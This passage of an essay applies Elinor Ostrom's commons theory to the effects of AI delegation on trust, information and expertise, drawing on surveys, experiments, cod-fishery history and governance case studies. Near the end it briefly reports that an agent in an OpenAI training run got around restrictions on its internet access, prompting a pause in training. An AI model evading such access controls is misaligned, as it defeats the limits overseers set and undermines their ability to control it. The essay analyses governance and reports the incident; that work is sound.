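One objection to treating trust like a shared pasture is that trust, unlike grass, often grows with use. The economist Albert Hirschman made this point in 1984 about what he called moral resources, such as benevolence and civic spirit, which can increase with use and decline without it. Ostrom wrote much the same about social capital, the norms and habits of cooperation that let a group act together. On this view, a village that relies on trust every day doesn't deplete it.

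Ostrom thought social capital improves with use as long as people keep their commitments, and Hirschman thought moral resources run short when a society relies on them too heavily. Trust can therefore grow or shrink with use, depending on whether people deal honestly or betray it.

A simple model shows how the two effects balance. Let *T* be a person's trust in strangers, from 0 to 1. An honest dealing closes a fraction *a* of the gap between *T* and 1, and a betrayal removes a fraction *b* of *T*. If a share *h* of dealings is honest, trust settles at

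*T* = *ha*/(*ha* + (1 − *h*)*b*)

If a betrayal weighs ten times as much as an honest dealing (*a* = 0.02, *b* = 0.2), trust settles at 0.91 when 99 per cent of dealings are honest, 0.66 when 95 per cent are, and 0.47 when 90 per cent are. These weights are invented, but whenever betrayals weigh more, a small increase in deception deprives honest people of much of the trust they deserve.

Trust declines when people don't use it, because they stop learning whether others are honest. Someone who has been cheated once and now buys only from friends never finds out that most other sellers are honest. Delegating to AI may have a similar effect. If two AI agents arrange a sale, neither owner learns much about the other's honesty.

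A fall in trust does no harm when the trust was misplaced. A pensioner is better off if he stops believing scammers who claim to be from his bank, even if he would then score as less trusting on a survey. He is harmed if he also starts hanging up on his real bank.

### Trust surveys before and after ChatGPT

The General Social Survey has asked Americans since 1972 whether most people can be trusted or whether you can't be too careful. Hernandez Ramones, Cooperman and colleagues (2025), of the Pew Research Center, report that the trusting share fell from 46 per cent in 1972 to 34 per cent in 2018, four years before ChatGPT was released. Pew's own survey of 36,908 people in 2023 and 2024 also found 34 per cent.

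More recent figures differ widely. An unsigned essay, Well-Being in America's *The Long Retreat of Trust*, gives the General Social Survey's 2024 figure as 24.8 per cent. A Marquette University poll in November 2025, reported by the Badger Institute, found 51 per cent, four points lower than in 2021. Trust can't have doubled within two years, so much of the gap must come from how the surveys chose people and worded the question. The General Social Survey's method has also changed. NORC (2025), which runs it, says the 2022 and 2024 rounds combined interviews with online answers, and people may admit distrust more readily online than to an interviewer.

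The World Values Survey asks a similar question. In its seventh wave, conducted mostly between 2017 and 2022, more than 60 per cent of people in the Nordic countries said that most people can be trusted, compared with fewer than 10 per cent in Colombia and Brazil. Most of these answers were recorded before chatbots were common, so differences that large must have other causes. Pew Research Center's *Americans’ Trust in One Another* points to personal experience, including job loss and discrimination.

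The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, found that 40 per cent of people had high or moderately high trust in their national government in 2025, while 43 per cent had low or no trust. According to the OECD's *Drivers of trust over time* (2026), trust fell between 2021 and 2023 and then held fairly steady on average. In Greece, however, it fell from 32 to 24 per cent between 2023 and 2025 (ot.gr, 2026). Chatbots spread through all these countries in those two years, so the Greek fall probably has a local cause. The OECD also found that people who feel they have a say in what government does trust it much more, but only 31 per cent feel they have one (*Socioeconomic conditions, political agency and trust*, 2026).

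Trust in the US federal government rose from 16 per cent in 2023 to 22 per cent in 2024, according to Pew Charitable Trusts. *Public trust in U.S. government falls near record low, Pew finds* (2025) reports that it then fell to 17 per cent in 2025, with sharp reversals between the parties. AI use grew throughout, so it can't easily explain both the rise and the fall.

AI could still have harmed trust while the average held steady, because something else may have offset its effect. To isolate that effect, a survey would have to compare people who encounter AI-written messages with similar people who don't, and by 2025 few people online could have avoided them. A person asked about "most people" may also think of her neighbours and not of the emails she deletes unread. These surveys measure trust, which can rise or fall without any change in how honest people are.

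### Suspicion of AI-written messages

Experiments can separate the effect of AI from that of other changes. *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) describes one in which Jakesch and others showed people real Airbnb profiles that hosts had written themselves. Readers trusted hosts less when their profiles were labeled as written with an AI assistant. In six later experiments, over 4,600 participants couldn't reliably tell AI-written self-descriptions from human ones. Readers therefore suspect honest writers about as often as they suspect anyone else.

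The penalty appears where readers believe that some messages come from AI and others don't. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) calls this the "Replicant Effect", a term from earlier research, and notes that Amazon's bookshop mixes AI-generated and human-written books. We would expect this effect from the camera market, since buyers worry most when good and bad listings look alike.

But readers may not be suspicious unless something prompts them. *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025) reports that people still form overly positive impressions of others from their written messages, despite widespread AI use. If so, AI has made the messages less informative and readers haven't yet adjusted. Trust would look healthy in a survey, but some of it would be misplaced.

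*Echoes of Doubt* randomly assigned 897 Canadian adults to watch videos showing how AI tools can produce political disinformation or art. The videos made people more likely to call online news false, but no better at telling true stories from false ones.

A much larger experiment found that lower trust needn't drive readers away. For *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*, Campante, Durante and colleagues (2026) worked with the German newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung*. About 17,200 readers, 94 per cent of them subscribers, took one of two quizzes in early 2025. Half were asked to spot AI-generated pictures and got only 28 per cent right. The others were asked where news photographs came from.

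The AI quiz raised concern about misinformation by 0.31 standard deviations, enough to move an average reader past about 12 per cent of the others. Trust in news outlets and platforms fell by only 0.05 standard deviations (0.1 in Campante and colleagues' abstract). Yet daily visits to the newspaper's site rose by 2.5 per cent over the next three days, and about a third fewer subscribers had cancelled after five months. Campante and colleagues explain that AI makes every source less reliable, but a careful newspaper can limit the damage and so becomes more valuable than before relative to the alternatives.

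The extra visits came from heavy readers, while light readers' habits didn't change. That is good for a respected newspaper but less good for generalized trust, because people who retreat to a source they already know have stopped relying on strangers. Trust that anyone could draw on becomes more like a toll good, available to subscribers. The alarm may not last, since a February 2026 survey of a different sample found no effect on concern.

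### Calling real evidence fake

Once people know that AI can fabricate recordings, a guilty person can dismiss a real one as fake, taking advantage of doubt that other people's forgeries created. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named this advantage the liar's dividend, as the Brennan Center explains.

In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) tested this effect in five experiments with over 15,000 American adults. Participants read about or watched a real scandal in which a former politician had said something offensive. They then saw either no response from the politician or an invented one that called the story false. Some of the invented responses stressed how hard it is to know what's true, and others blamed political enemies.

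These lies raised support for the politician by 0.17 and 0.21 standard deviations respectively when used against written reports. In the first experiment, the share of people opposed to the politician fell from about 44 per cent to between 32 and 34 per cent. Against video reports, the lies failed in three of four tests. A fact-check removed the gain in the one experiment that included one, though that gain was small.

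It is less clear that misinformation created the dividend. Claiming "misinformation" worked only 0.06 standard deviations better than a plain denial, a difference that chance could explain, and politicians were denying things long before deepfakes. Schiff and colleagues point out that plain denials may also work better now than they used to, but their experiments couldn't test this.

The data come from 2021 and 2022, when convincing fake video was rarer. Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, ran a smaller experiment in early 2024 with 182 people in Germany, most of them students. Participants watched real footage of an American state politician slurring a speech. They rated the politician's leadership at about 4.2 out of 7 when the politician supposedly called the video a deepfake, compared with 3.0 after an apology.

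That gap probably overstates the dividend, because an apology confirms that the politician was drunk. Only about a sixth of the effect ran through participants' belief that the video was fake, and no group saw the politician keep quiet or simply deny it. The experiment therefore shows that confessing hurts a politician, but gives weaker evidence that people now doubt video.

Neither study found that a false claim lowered trust in the media compared with silence (Schiff) or an apology (Grohmann), with one exception. In one of Schiff and colleagues' experiments, trust was 0.12 standard deviations lower after a misinformation claim than after an apology, perhaps because an apology confirms that the reporters were right. These results support half of the case for trust as a depletable stock, since the liar gains but one lie does no measurable damage to the shared resource. Damage could still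 accumulate, as it does when many cows graze a pasture, but the experiments didn't test what happens when people hear the same excuse many times.

A liar's reputation can also keep people from believing his claim that a real recording is fake. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) follows a case in Sudan in which a man named Ardol dismissed an authentic recording as AI-made. Most commenters didn't believe him. Some cited his bad reputation. Others thought AI couldn't have produced the recording's insider jokes and local jargon, a reason that gets weaker as AI improves.

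In court, a false claim can be useful even if nobody believes it. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) makes this argument about international criminal trials, where a commander might say that someone cloned his voice. The claim takes one sentence to make, but the other side may need experts to answer it. The maintainers of curl had the same problem with made-up security reports.

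### Signatures, labels and reputations

A provenance mark is a digital signature that a camera or program attaches to a file so that others can check where it came from and whether anyone has altered it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats the liar's dividend for a genuine recording without such a mark as the probability that a reasonable viewer assigns to its being fake.

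Suppose 1,000 real recordings and 50 fakes are in circulation, and nobody can forge a signature.

| Real recordings that carry a signature | Unsigned recordings that are real | Chance that an unsigned recording is real |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 of 1,050 | 95% |
| 90% | 100 of 150 | 67% |
| 99% | 10 of 60 | 17% |

Signed recordings become very hard to deny, but unsigned ones lose most of their credibility even though the number of fakes hasn't changed. This pressures everyone to sign, and it hurts witnesses who have old phones or who remove the signature because it could identify them. A signature also can't show that the scene wasn't staged.

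Disclosure labels have a different weakness, because they rely on the sender's honesty. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* cites 13 experiments with more than 3,000 participants in which people who disclosed AI use lost trust, whether or not readers already suspected it. Since readers can't reliably detect AI text, people who don't disclose it usually keep readers' trust. A disclosure rule without a way to catch offenders therefore penalises the people who obey it. A label saying that a person has checked the text and takes responsibility for it might work better, because it gives readers a reason to trust the text. English Wikipedia's deletion rule already depends on whether someone has reviewed a page.

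Labels on deepfakes are also less effective than their supporters hope. *The Continued Influence of AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Despite Transparency Warnings* (2026) found that a fake video still influenced people who believed a warning and knew the video was fake.

Reputation systems have worked better, at least in markets. In an experiment that Paul Resnick and others published in 2006, an established eBay dealer sold matched lots of postcards under his usual name and under new ones. Buyers paid about 8 per cent more when they could see his long record. That premium gives a seller something to lose by cheating. Each honest sale also adds to the record, so the system renews trust in the way Hirschman and Ostrom described.

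Reputation works only if a bad name is hard to shed. Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick showed in 2001 that when new names are free, people have to treat every newcomer with suspicion, since any of them may be a cheat starting again. AI makes this worse because one person's accounts can post plausible reviews of one another. A registry that ties all of a person's agents to one lasting identifier would help here too, and honest newcomers would gain the most.

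Professional certification lets people trust a newcomer before she has a record. A patient can trust a young surgeon because an examining body has tested her and can strike her off. But Chiara Farronato and others found that customers on an American home-repair platform chose by price and reviews and took little notice of whether a tradesperson had a verified licence. A licence can still protect customers who never look at it, provided the licensing body removes people who cheat and they can't return under another name.

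## Whether slow decline can be seen in time

Törbel's villagers could count cows, and Valencia's farmers could watch the water in their canals. Nobody can see at a glance how many web pages are still accurate, or how many young surgeons could operate if the software failed. If people notice a decline only when little is left, the right to make their own rules comes too late to prevent it.

Ostrom thought that several conditions help users organise, including reliable signs of the resource's condition, a predictable yield and a stock that isn't yet exhausted. Ostrom (1999), in *Self-Governance and Forest Resources*, adds that the signs can come from ordinary use. For example, people who regularly gather medicinal plants learn how the forest is doing. Someone who sends an AI agent to gather the plants may not learn this.

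Poor information can make better rules seem not worth the effort. Suppose they would save a forum member $60 worth of time a year, and her share of the work of agreeing on them, adapting to them and monitoring them comes to $40. If the available figures show only a third of the real damage, she expects to save only $20 and keeps the existing rules.

### How long a decline can hide

When a yield swings from year to year, users can't easily tell overuse from bad luck. Ostrom points to the collapse of California's sardine industry as an example. Imagine a resource that loses 3 per cent of its original size every year, while each yearly measurement is off by a random amount. A straight line fitted to *n* measurements gives the yearly change with a standard error of

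*σ*/√(*n*(*n*² − 1)/12)

where *σ* is the typical size of the random error. The table shows how many measurements it takes for the decline to reach twice its standard error, which gives about an even chance of detecting it by the usual test.

| Typical random error | Yearly measurements needed | Resource lost by then |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6 | 15% |
| 10% | 9 | 24% |
| 20% | 13 | 36% |

With a 10 per cent error, measuring every quarter would shorten the wait from eight years to five, provided that errors in neighbouring quarters are unrelated. In either case, measurement has to start before the decline begins.

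### Shifting baselines

People may miss a slow decline because they never saw the original condition. In 1995 the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly described "shifting baseline syndrome", in which each generation takes the condition it first met as normal. A young fisher compares today's catch with what he caught when he started fishing, when the stock had already shrunk, so he sees only a small part of the total loss.

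*Global synthesis indicates widespread occurrence of shifting baseline syndrome* (Soga and Gaston, 2024) reviews 73 studies that compared people of different ages or levels of experience. Of 77 measures of perception, 64 showed a clear direction. In 55 of those, older people had the higher baseline, meaning they remembered a better environment or had noticed more decline. The pattern was strongest for depleted natural resources, mostly fisheries, where it appeared in 22 of 23 measures.

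This count ignores the size of each difference and whether it was statistically significant. Soga and Gaston also warn that fisheries studies that found no effect may have gone unpublished. Comparing age groups can't by itself rule out that older people remember the past too fondly. But about four fifths of the measures came from fishers, farmers and others who work with the resource, so even daily contact doesn't seem to prevent the problem.

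With AI, a new baseline may form in only a few years. A programmer who learned the trade in 2025 may never have relied on strangers' answers on a public site, and so won't miss them. Older users can also fail to notice the loss if they forget what a search used to turn up.

### Newfoundland's cod

In 1992 Canada closed the commercial fishery for northern cod off Newfoundland and Labrador. *Spatial and temporal variation in the density of northern cod* reports what research ships caught when they sampled the stock with trawl nets. Between 1981 and 1992, the share of tows that caught less than 100 kilograms rose gradually from 76 to 97 per cent, while the share that caught 100 to 500 kilograms fell from 22 to 2 per cent. But the share that caught more than 500 kilograms stayed at about 1.5 per cent until 1992, when such catches disappeared.

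A fishing captain looks for dense patches of fish, and as long as some remain, he can fill his net about as fast as before. Suppose poor, medium and rich tows bring up an average of 20, 250 and 1,000 kilograms (invented figures). A random tow would have yielded about 85 kilograms in 1981 and 39 in 1992, a fall of more than half, while a captain who always found a rich patch would have caught 1,000 kilograms in both years. Canada's official estimates of the stock relied partly on the trawlers' catch rates, which helped make the estimates too high.

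Inshore fishers used stationary traps and gillnets. *Temporal changes in harvesting dynamics of Canadian inshore fisheries* finds that they reported catch rates falling by 40 per cent in traps and 75 per cent in gillnets between 1980 and 1991. They had made up for some of the loss by using finer mesh and larger traps and leaving their gear in the water longer, so these figures probably understate the decline. Unreported catches may also have trebled, which would have made the official catch statistics less reliable.

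The inshore fishers saw warning signs and objected, but they didn't set the catch limits. In 1986 their association published a review by university biologists who argued that the official estimates were too high, but the fishery stayed open for another six years.

Even an accurate count can mislead if it combines different kinds of things. *Telling the same story* describes a Brazilian fishing village where large, valuable species declined and fishers replaced them with less valuable but more abundant ones. Anyone who looked only at the total weight of the catch could have missed the change.

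### Community monitors in six countries

If users can't see the resource, someone can try to show it to them. Slough, Rubenson and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Adoption of community monitoring improves common pool resource management across contexts* by introducing monitoring in 400 randomly chosen communities and comparing them with 347 others.

| Country | Resource | Main threat | Communities with monitors | Communities without |
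|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Groundwater | Drought and overuse | 80 | 40 |
| China | Surface water | Pollution | 80 | 80 |
| Costa Rica | Groundwater | Drought and overuse | 81 | 80 |
| Liberia | Forest | Cutting by residents | 60 | 60 |
| Peru | Forest | Extraction by outsiders | 39 | 37 |
| Uganda | Forest | Cutting by residents | 60 | 50 |

In a policy brief with the same title, Purohit describes how the monitoring worked. Outside organisations trained local monitors and paid them to report every month or quarter for at least a year. Residents received the findings through leaflets and meetings. In five countries, at least 80 per cent of the communities kept monitoring in every quarter.

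Monitoring reduced use or pollution of the resource and increased people's knowledge of it and satisfaction with it. Slough and colleagues call the effects modest, and Purohit says they were largest where overuse was most severe. Monitoring had no consistent effect on people's willingness to protect the resource, which rose in Liberia and fell in Peru.

Brazil was the exception on take-up. The organisers had less presence there, and some communities couldn't use the water-level sensors. *Understanding uptake of community groundwater monitoring in rural Brazil* adds that communities were less likely to monitor where people found it hard to coordinate. Costa Rica's monitors also measured groundwater and kept going, so it is possible to monitor a hidden resource.

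A year is too short to show whether monitoring lasts once the payments end. *The Concept, Practice, Application, and Results of Locally Based Monitoring* describes earlier programmes that stopped when their funding did, and written reports that piled up until termites ate them. Monitoring also does little good unless someone has the power to act on the information. *Cooperation of the commons* (2021) describes a randomised trial on Namibia's communal rangelands, where a four-year programme improved eight of 13 social and behavioural measures but had either no effect or a harmful effect on the rangeland's health. One possible reason is that the communities couldn't control grazing.

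### Stock, flow and early warning

For cod, the stock is the fish in the sea, and the flows are the young fish that join it and the fish that die or are caught. The growing share of nearly empty survey tows was an early warning. The same distinctions apply to information, trust and expertise, though less precisely.

Accurate pages go out of date unless people correct or replace them. Justified trust in strangers grows with honest dealings and shrinks with betrayals. A profession runs short of experts as they retire unless trainees take their place.

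| Resource | Possible early warning | Lag | Bias | Who holds the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Share of correct pages in a random sample on fixed subjects, including new ones | Months | Misses pages behind logins; checkers make mistakes | Anyone allowed to crawl the pages |
| Trust | Price gap between established and unknown sellers of identical goods | Weeks | Covers markets only; refund guarantees hide distrust | Marketplaces, or researchers who run test sales |
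| Expertise | Share of planted errors that trainees catch without AI | About a year, but long before a shortage of experts | People try harder in a test | Employers and licensing bodies |

None of these measures is standard, and each needs testing. The price gap could widen because fraud has increased or because buyers have become needlessly afraid, so interpreting it also requires a count of actual fraud.

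Organisations' existing indicators mostly measure output, which can rise while the stock shrinks. Suppose an online encyclopedia has 40 reviewers who can each check 25 new articles a month, and its writers produce 1,000 a month. With AI, the writers produce 1,600, but ten reviewers leave. Output rises by 60 per cent, but the number of checked articles falls from 1,000 to 750. A firm that stops training juniors can likewise finish more work every year until its seniors retire.

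An AI search assistant may hide a decline much as the trawlers did. It skips the worthless pages and brings back the few good ones, so its user keeps getting good answers while the typical page gets worse. The assistant's logs could give warning by showing how many pages it rejected for each one it used. A trawler's log could have given a similar warning if it had recorded search time as well as the catch.

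### Measuring AI conversations

The companies that run AI systems can already measure some kinds of delegation. In January 2026, researchers from Anthropic and two other institutions published *Who's in Charge?*, which covers 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. They looked for three ways a conversation might disempower its user. The AI might distort the user's picture of reality, or the user might hand over moral judgments to it, or let it decide or script personal actions, such as a message ending a relationship.

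One model screened out conversations with little relevance, and a stronger one rated the rest from none to severe. More than 95 per cent of its ratings were within one level of a human's. Other software grouped the conversations and summarised each group, so researchers could study patterns without reading private chats.

Severe potential for distorting reality appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The severe forms of the other two were rarer, but each still appeared in more than one in 10,000 conversations. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, and in less than 1 per cent of those on software. Some conversations also showed signs of actual harm. In 0.048 per cent, users seemed to have adopted a false belief and often to have acted on it. In 0.018 per cent, they had taken an action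 that didn't reflect their values, typically sending a message the AI had drafted and then regretting it.

Users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. They were less pleased when they had already acted and regretted it. Satisfaction scores are therefore a poor early warning, since they may stay high until after the harm has occurred.

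The study couldn't follow a person from one conversation to the next, so it missed most later regrets. It covered one company's chatbot, and other chatbots may attract different users and answer them differently. It counted loss of skill as disempowerment only if the skill mattered to seeing the world accurately or acting on one's values. For a shared resource, the largest omission is the effect on people outside the chat. If a user sends a scripted love letter and is happy with the result, the study can't show what the recipient believed about it or whether she trusts later letters less.

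The trend is harder to interpret than the rates. Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations only for a limited time, so the researchers had to use more than 500,000 conversations that users had chosen to rate. Moderate or severe potential became more common in these between late 2024 and late 2025, even within the riskiest subjects. But as models improve, fewer people may submit complaints about simple failures, which would make the remaining problems a larger share of the sample. Deleting private chats protects privacy, but a company that does so has to save anonymous totals at the time if anyone is to have a baseline later.

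### What outsiders can check

*Who's in Charge?* includes its rating instructions, so another company could repeat the measurement on its own chats, but an outsider couldn't because the conversations are private. The European Union's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request internal data from very large platforms and search engines, under detailed rules that took effect in October 2025. Requests must concern risks such as harm to public debate or health. This access could help researchers measure AI-written posts on a large social network, but it doesn't cover every chatbot or a company's internal decisions.

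Labels let outsiders count some AI use. Anyone can tally the edits made with Korean Wikipedia's translation tool, because the software marks them automatically. The labels on Linux and LLVM code depend on contributors' honesty, so a rising count could mean more AI use or more honest labelling. Decisions may leave no public trace. A rejected job applicant usually can't tell whether a person read her letter, and a regulator would have to ask employers to report how many applications a machine had rejected.

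### Decline or a change of venue?

People can also warn of a decline that hasn't happened. *Addressing environmental misperceptions for nature recovery* points out that people can misjudge how much nature has improved as well as how much it has deteriorated. If programmers move their questions from Stack Overflow to another public site rather than into private chats, Stack Overflow's figures show a collapse even though the public still has access to the answers.

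Rose, deYoung and colleagues (2000), in *Distribution shifts and overfishing the northern cod (Gadus morhua)*, argue that the cod moved south in the early 1990s even as the stock as a whole declined. Densities in the south rose to four times their 1980s level. Cod caught there could produce as much natural antifreeze as northern fish, which suggests they had come from the north. *Spatial and temporal variation in the density of northern cod* finds no such shift. If Rose and colleagues are right, a survey of only the south would have shown a large increase, and a survey of only the north would have overstated the loss.

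A baseline fixed in advance guards against both mistakes. Before a new AI tool arrives, a programmers' association could choose 200 questions, set rules for adding questions about new software, and record how many a beginner can answer correctly from public sources in ten minutes. It would also decide how far that number must fall, and for how long, before it responds. If posts on one site halve but beginners do as well as before, the answers have probably moved elsewhere or were already in the archive. A drop in beginners' scores while posts hold steady would mean there is a decline that the site's figures don't show.

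The association would have to publish the questions' subjects and its scoring rules at the start but keep the questions private so that no one could post the answers. It would also have to repeat the test with and without AI. A result that holds up only with a paid chatbot would show that people can still get the knowledge, but no longer from a source that everyone shares.

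## Polycentric governance at global scale and AI speed

A programmers' association can test whether beginners still find answers, and it can set rules for its own members, but it can't make a company on another continent change its AI model. A world authority might be able to, but it would know very little about how programmers learn. For problems like this, Ostrom favoured polycentric governance, in which many independent centres make decisions.

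Her husband Vincent had helped develop the idea for cities. Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren (1961) thought a metropolitan area's existing patchwork of towns and districts might work, though many people thought the ideal was one dominant government, which the three called "Gargantua". In a passage quoted in *Polycentrism*, they say independent centres form a system to the extent that they take account of their competitors, make contracts and cooperate, or use "central mechanisms to resolve conflicts". Meeting this definition doesn't guarantee a good result, and McGinnis, who later worked with Elinor Ostrom, stresses that nobody can presume an orderly outcome.

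Different problems need decision-making centres of different sizes. Pasadena had severe smog but couldn't control the air over the rest of southern California, so county districts took on the problem, and the state became increasingly involved. A smaller body can manage a neighbourhood playground. With AI, a hospital can decide when its trainees work unaided, a website can decide which crawlers to admit, and a government can decide what developers must disclose.

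*Polycentricity* also includes an overarching set of rules in its definition. Without such rules, a centre may profit from damage that others bear. The officials who sold grazing permits in Altanbulag, for example, were an independent centre.

### Local knowledge, trial and back-up

People who live with a resource often know things that planners don't. In Nepal, a government project called Chiregad replaced five irrigation systems that farmers had built from mud, stone and trees. Its designers concentrated on the engineering and didn't study the farmers' rules. The new system has never supplied water consistently to more than two of the villages. Ostrom and colleagues also compare 97 farmer-owned systems with 21 government-owned ones. At the tail of the canals, where water arrives last, farmers used their land for the equivalent of 2.37 full seasons a year under farmer ownership and 1.82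 under government ownership. Government systems still delivered less water to the tail after adjustment for size, slope and other differences.

Many centres can also try different rules at the same time. Ostrom and colleagues say this makes disaster everywhere much less likely, though a mistake in any one place is no less likely. Suppose each of ten centres has a one in five chance of choosing a ruinous rule. On average two will fail, but if their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten fail is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. A single authority with the same chance of error, choosing one rule for all ten places, would ruin all of them one time in five.

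Overlapping rules provide a backup when one rule fails. *The Struggle to Govern the Commons* recommends mixing markets, government and self-governance, partly because people who are good at evading one type of rule may have more trouble evading several types. A company whose crawler ignores robots.txt may still face blocking software and a lawsuit.

The evidence for these advantages is uneven. Nested levels had the weakest support of any design principle in the case studies, and simulated AI agents that could choose among several leaders still lost nearly all the gains to those leaders. Research on online communities is somewhat more encouraging. *Polycentric Information Commons* (Mindel, 2018) describes four useful practices: regulating boundaries, adapting rules in small steps, sharing accountability and recognising the people who provide the resource. It reports that polycentric mechanisms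 helped open collaboration projects end episodes of "information pollution" sooner. The research predates ChatGPT, so it doesn't show how well these mechanisms work when polluting takes almost no effort.

### Six obstacles to a global commons

In 1999, Ostrom and colleagues gave six reasons why lessons from villages might not work for the whole planet.

| Obstacle | Why it matters | How it applies to AI delegation |
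|---|---|---|
| Number of participants | Agreement and enforcement get harder | There are hundreds of millions of users, but few developers make the leading models |
| Cultural diversity | People share fewer interests and assumptions | Communities disagree about which uses of AI are acceptable |
| Linked resources | Damage to one resource spreads to others | With fewer experts, fewer people can correct public information |
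| Accelerating change | Past lessons apply less and less | A new model can change the load on a resource within months |
| Voluntary treaties | Governments can hold out for special privileges | This affects treaties, but not the rules of a website or a profession |
| Only one globe | There is nowhere to move after a mistake | Websites and professions can try different rules, though many use the same models |

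AI delegation is easier to govern than the climate in the last two respects. A country that cuts carbon emissions pays for the cuts but shares the benefit with the whole world, whereas a forum that limits machine-written posts gets most of the benefit itself, so it has a reason to act before anyone else does. Expertise falls in between, because a country that trains surgeons keeps many of them but loses some to richer countries. Trust between strangers is more like the climate, because an honest marketplace can protect its own customers, but those customers still get fake messages from everywhere else.

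Accelerating change may be the worst obstacle to polycentric governance of AI. Ostrom and colleagues already worried that "learning by doing" was getting harder. *The Struggle to Govern the Commons* lists moderate rates of change among five conditions that make a commons easier to govern. The others are that use is easy to monitor, users often meet face to face, outsiders are easy to exclude, and users support enforcement. Several of these conditions can hold for a software project, whose maintainers know one another and can close the project to strangers, but hardly any hold for trust between strangers.

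*Design Principles for Local and Global Commons* gives three reasons to learn from small cases. Many local and global problems are similar in substance, they have the same underlying logic, and a global regime that undermines local cooperation is unlikely to last. For example, a treaty that gave every registered crawler access to every public website would take away website owners' right to refuse, and some would probably move their pages behind a login.

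### Stern's revised principles

Stern (2011), in *Design principles for global commons*, examined which of Ostrom's eight principles would work for global resources and for the risks of emerging technologies. He dropped the principle of clear boundaries because it makes little sense to draw a line around the users of something everyone uses. He kept the others, some with doubts, and rewrote three of them.

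Most users can't take part in making a global rule, so Stern asks for meaningful participation by the full range of people with an interest in the rule. He wants monitors who are independent of the users, because the largest users are usually best placed to measure the damage and have a reason to under-report it. Higher authorities should also give local groups the knowledge and other resources they need to make rules, rather than just leave them alone.

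An AI company is in much the same position as Stern's large users. It has the logs of its agents' requests, but it earns money from the customers who use those agents. Websites could count the visits themselves, but they might not be able to tell which company's agents made them.

Stern added four principles: invest in science, combine scientific analysis with broad discussion, plan for institutions to change, and use several types of institution. A 1994 US rule on the by-products of disinfecting water shows how the second and third can work together. The negotiators reached an interim agreement that included plans to collect more information and reconsider the rule in light of it. AI legislation could do the same by setting a review date and specifying in advance what data the reviewers will need.

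Self-rule can harm outsiders, a problem villages seldom face on this scale. Stern warns that local governments and companies can push the damage they cause onto others, so a higher authority may have to restrict their freedom in some ways. *From Firms to Computation* (Harré, 2025) applies Ostrom's principles to AI agents inside firms, partly to keep human and AI agents working for the organisation's objectives. Even if a firm fully achieved this, its agents could still swamp other firms' staff with enquiries.

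### Ozone and carbon dioxide

The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty, limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Before the treaty, these chemicals were building up in the air faster than carbon dioxide. By the early 1990s the buildup had slowed, and *The Struggle to Govern the Commons* reported in 2003 that their concentration seemed to have stabilised. International efforts to limit greenhouse gases had by then made no difference to concentrations of those gases.

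The ozone treaty's binding core set dates for cutting production of ozone-depleting chemicals and restricted trade in them with countries that stayed outside. Poorer countries got extra time and, later, money. Many other centres contributed. National governments controlled their own producers, companies developed substitutes, and expert panels reported regularly, so governments could tighten the limits as they learned more. It also helped that relatively few companies made the chemicals.

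Climate governance has more decision-making centres and a weaker central agreement. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country chooses its own target and faces no penalty for missing it. Independent action has still helped make clean technology cheaper. Japan, Germany and China supported solar power at different times and in different ways, and the price of solar panels fell by about 90% in a decade. But these efforts haven't kept total emissions within a limit, and carbon dioxide in the atmosphere was still rising in 2025.

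The comparison can't show that a stricter climate treaty would have worked. Carbon dioxide comes from almost every part of the economy, and replacing fossil fuels is much harder than replacing the gas in a refrigerator.

AI delegation resembles both ozone depletion and climate change. A few companies make the leading models, just as a few made the chemicals that destroyed ozone. Like carbon emissions, the wear on shared resources comes from an enormous number of separate uses, most of them worthwhile to somebody. But scientists could measure both kinds of gas in the air, while no instrument gives a single measure of trust or expertise.

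### Rules and pledges in 2026

By autumn 2026, many centres were making decisions about AI, but no binding rule covered all the leading developers worldwide.

| Measure | Timing | Who can enforce it | Main concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU rules for general-purpose models | In force since August 2024, with duties from August 2025 and enforcement powers from August 2026 | European Commission | Severe risks, copyright and disclosure |
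| New York's RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025, effective from January 2027 | The state | Severe risks from advanced models |
| Illinois audits | Start in 2028 | The state | AI developers' practices |
| White House accord | Signed in September 2026 | Nobody | Companies' internal controls and outside audits |
| US–China channel | Announced in September 2026 | Nobody | AI incidents |
| Developers' own pauses | Days or weeks after a problem | The developer | Models that exceed their permitted limits |

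*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) describes an accord that relies on six companies to police themselves: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. In Ostrom's terms, the accord provides for monitoring but not for sanctions.

Developers' promises also depend on what their rivals do. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor. Hardin would have expected this, since a company that pauses alone bears the loss while its rivals keep developing.

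In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down together and committed his company to accepting outside evaluators on its premises. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. They look like Ostrom's conditional cooperators, who hold back if others will too. But letting evaluators in is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a lead.

OpenAI made larger sacrifices when it paused some training for two weeks in August. In September, after an agent in a training run got around restrictions on its internet access, the company said it would pause other training of its most capable models. These pauses show that a developer can act within days when it finds a problem in its own systems, but a forum's loss of contributors doesn't alert developers in the same way.

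### Lead times and four-month doublings

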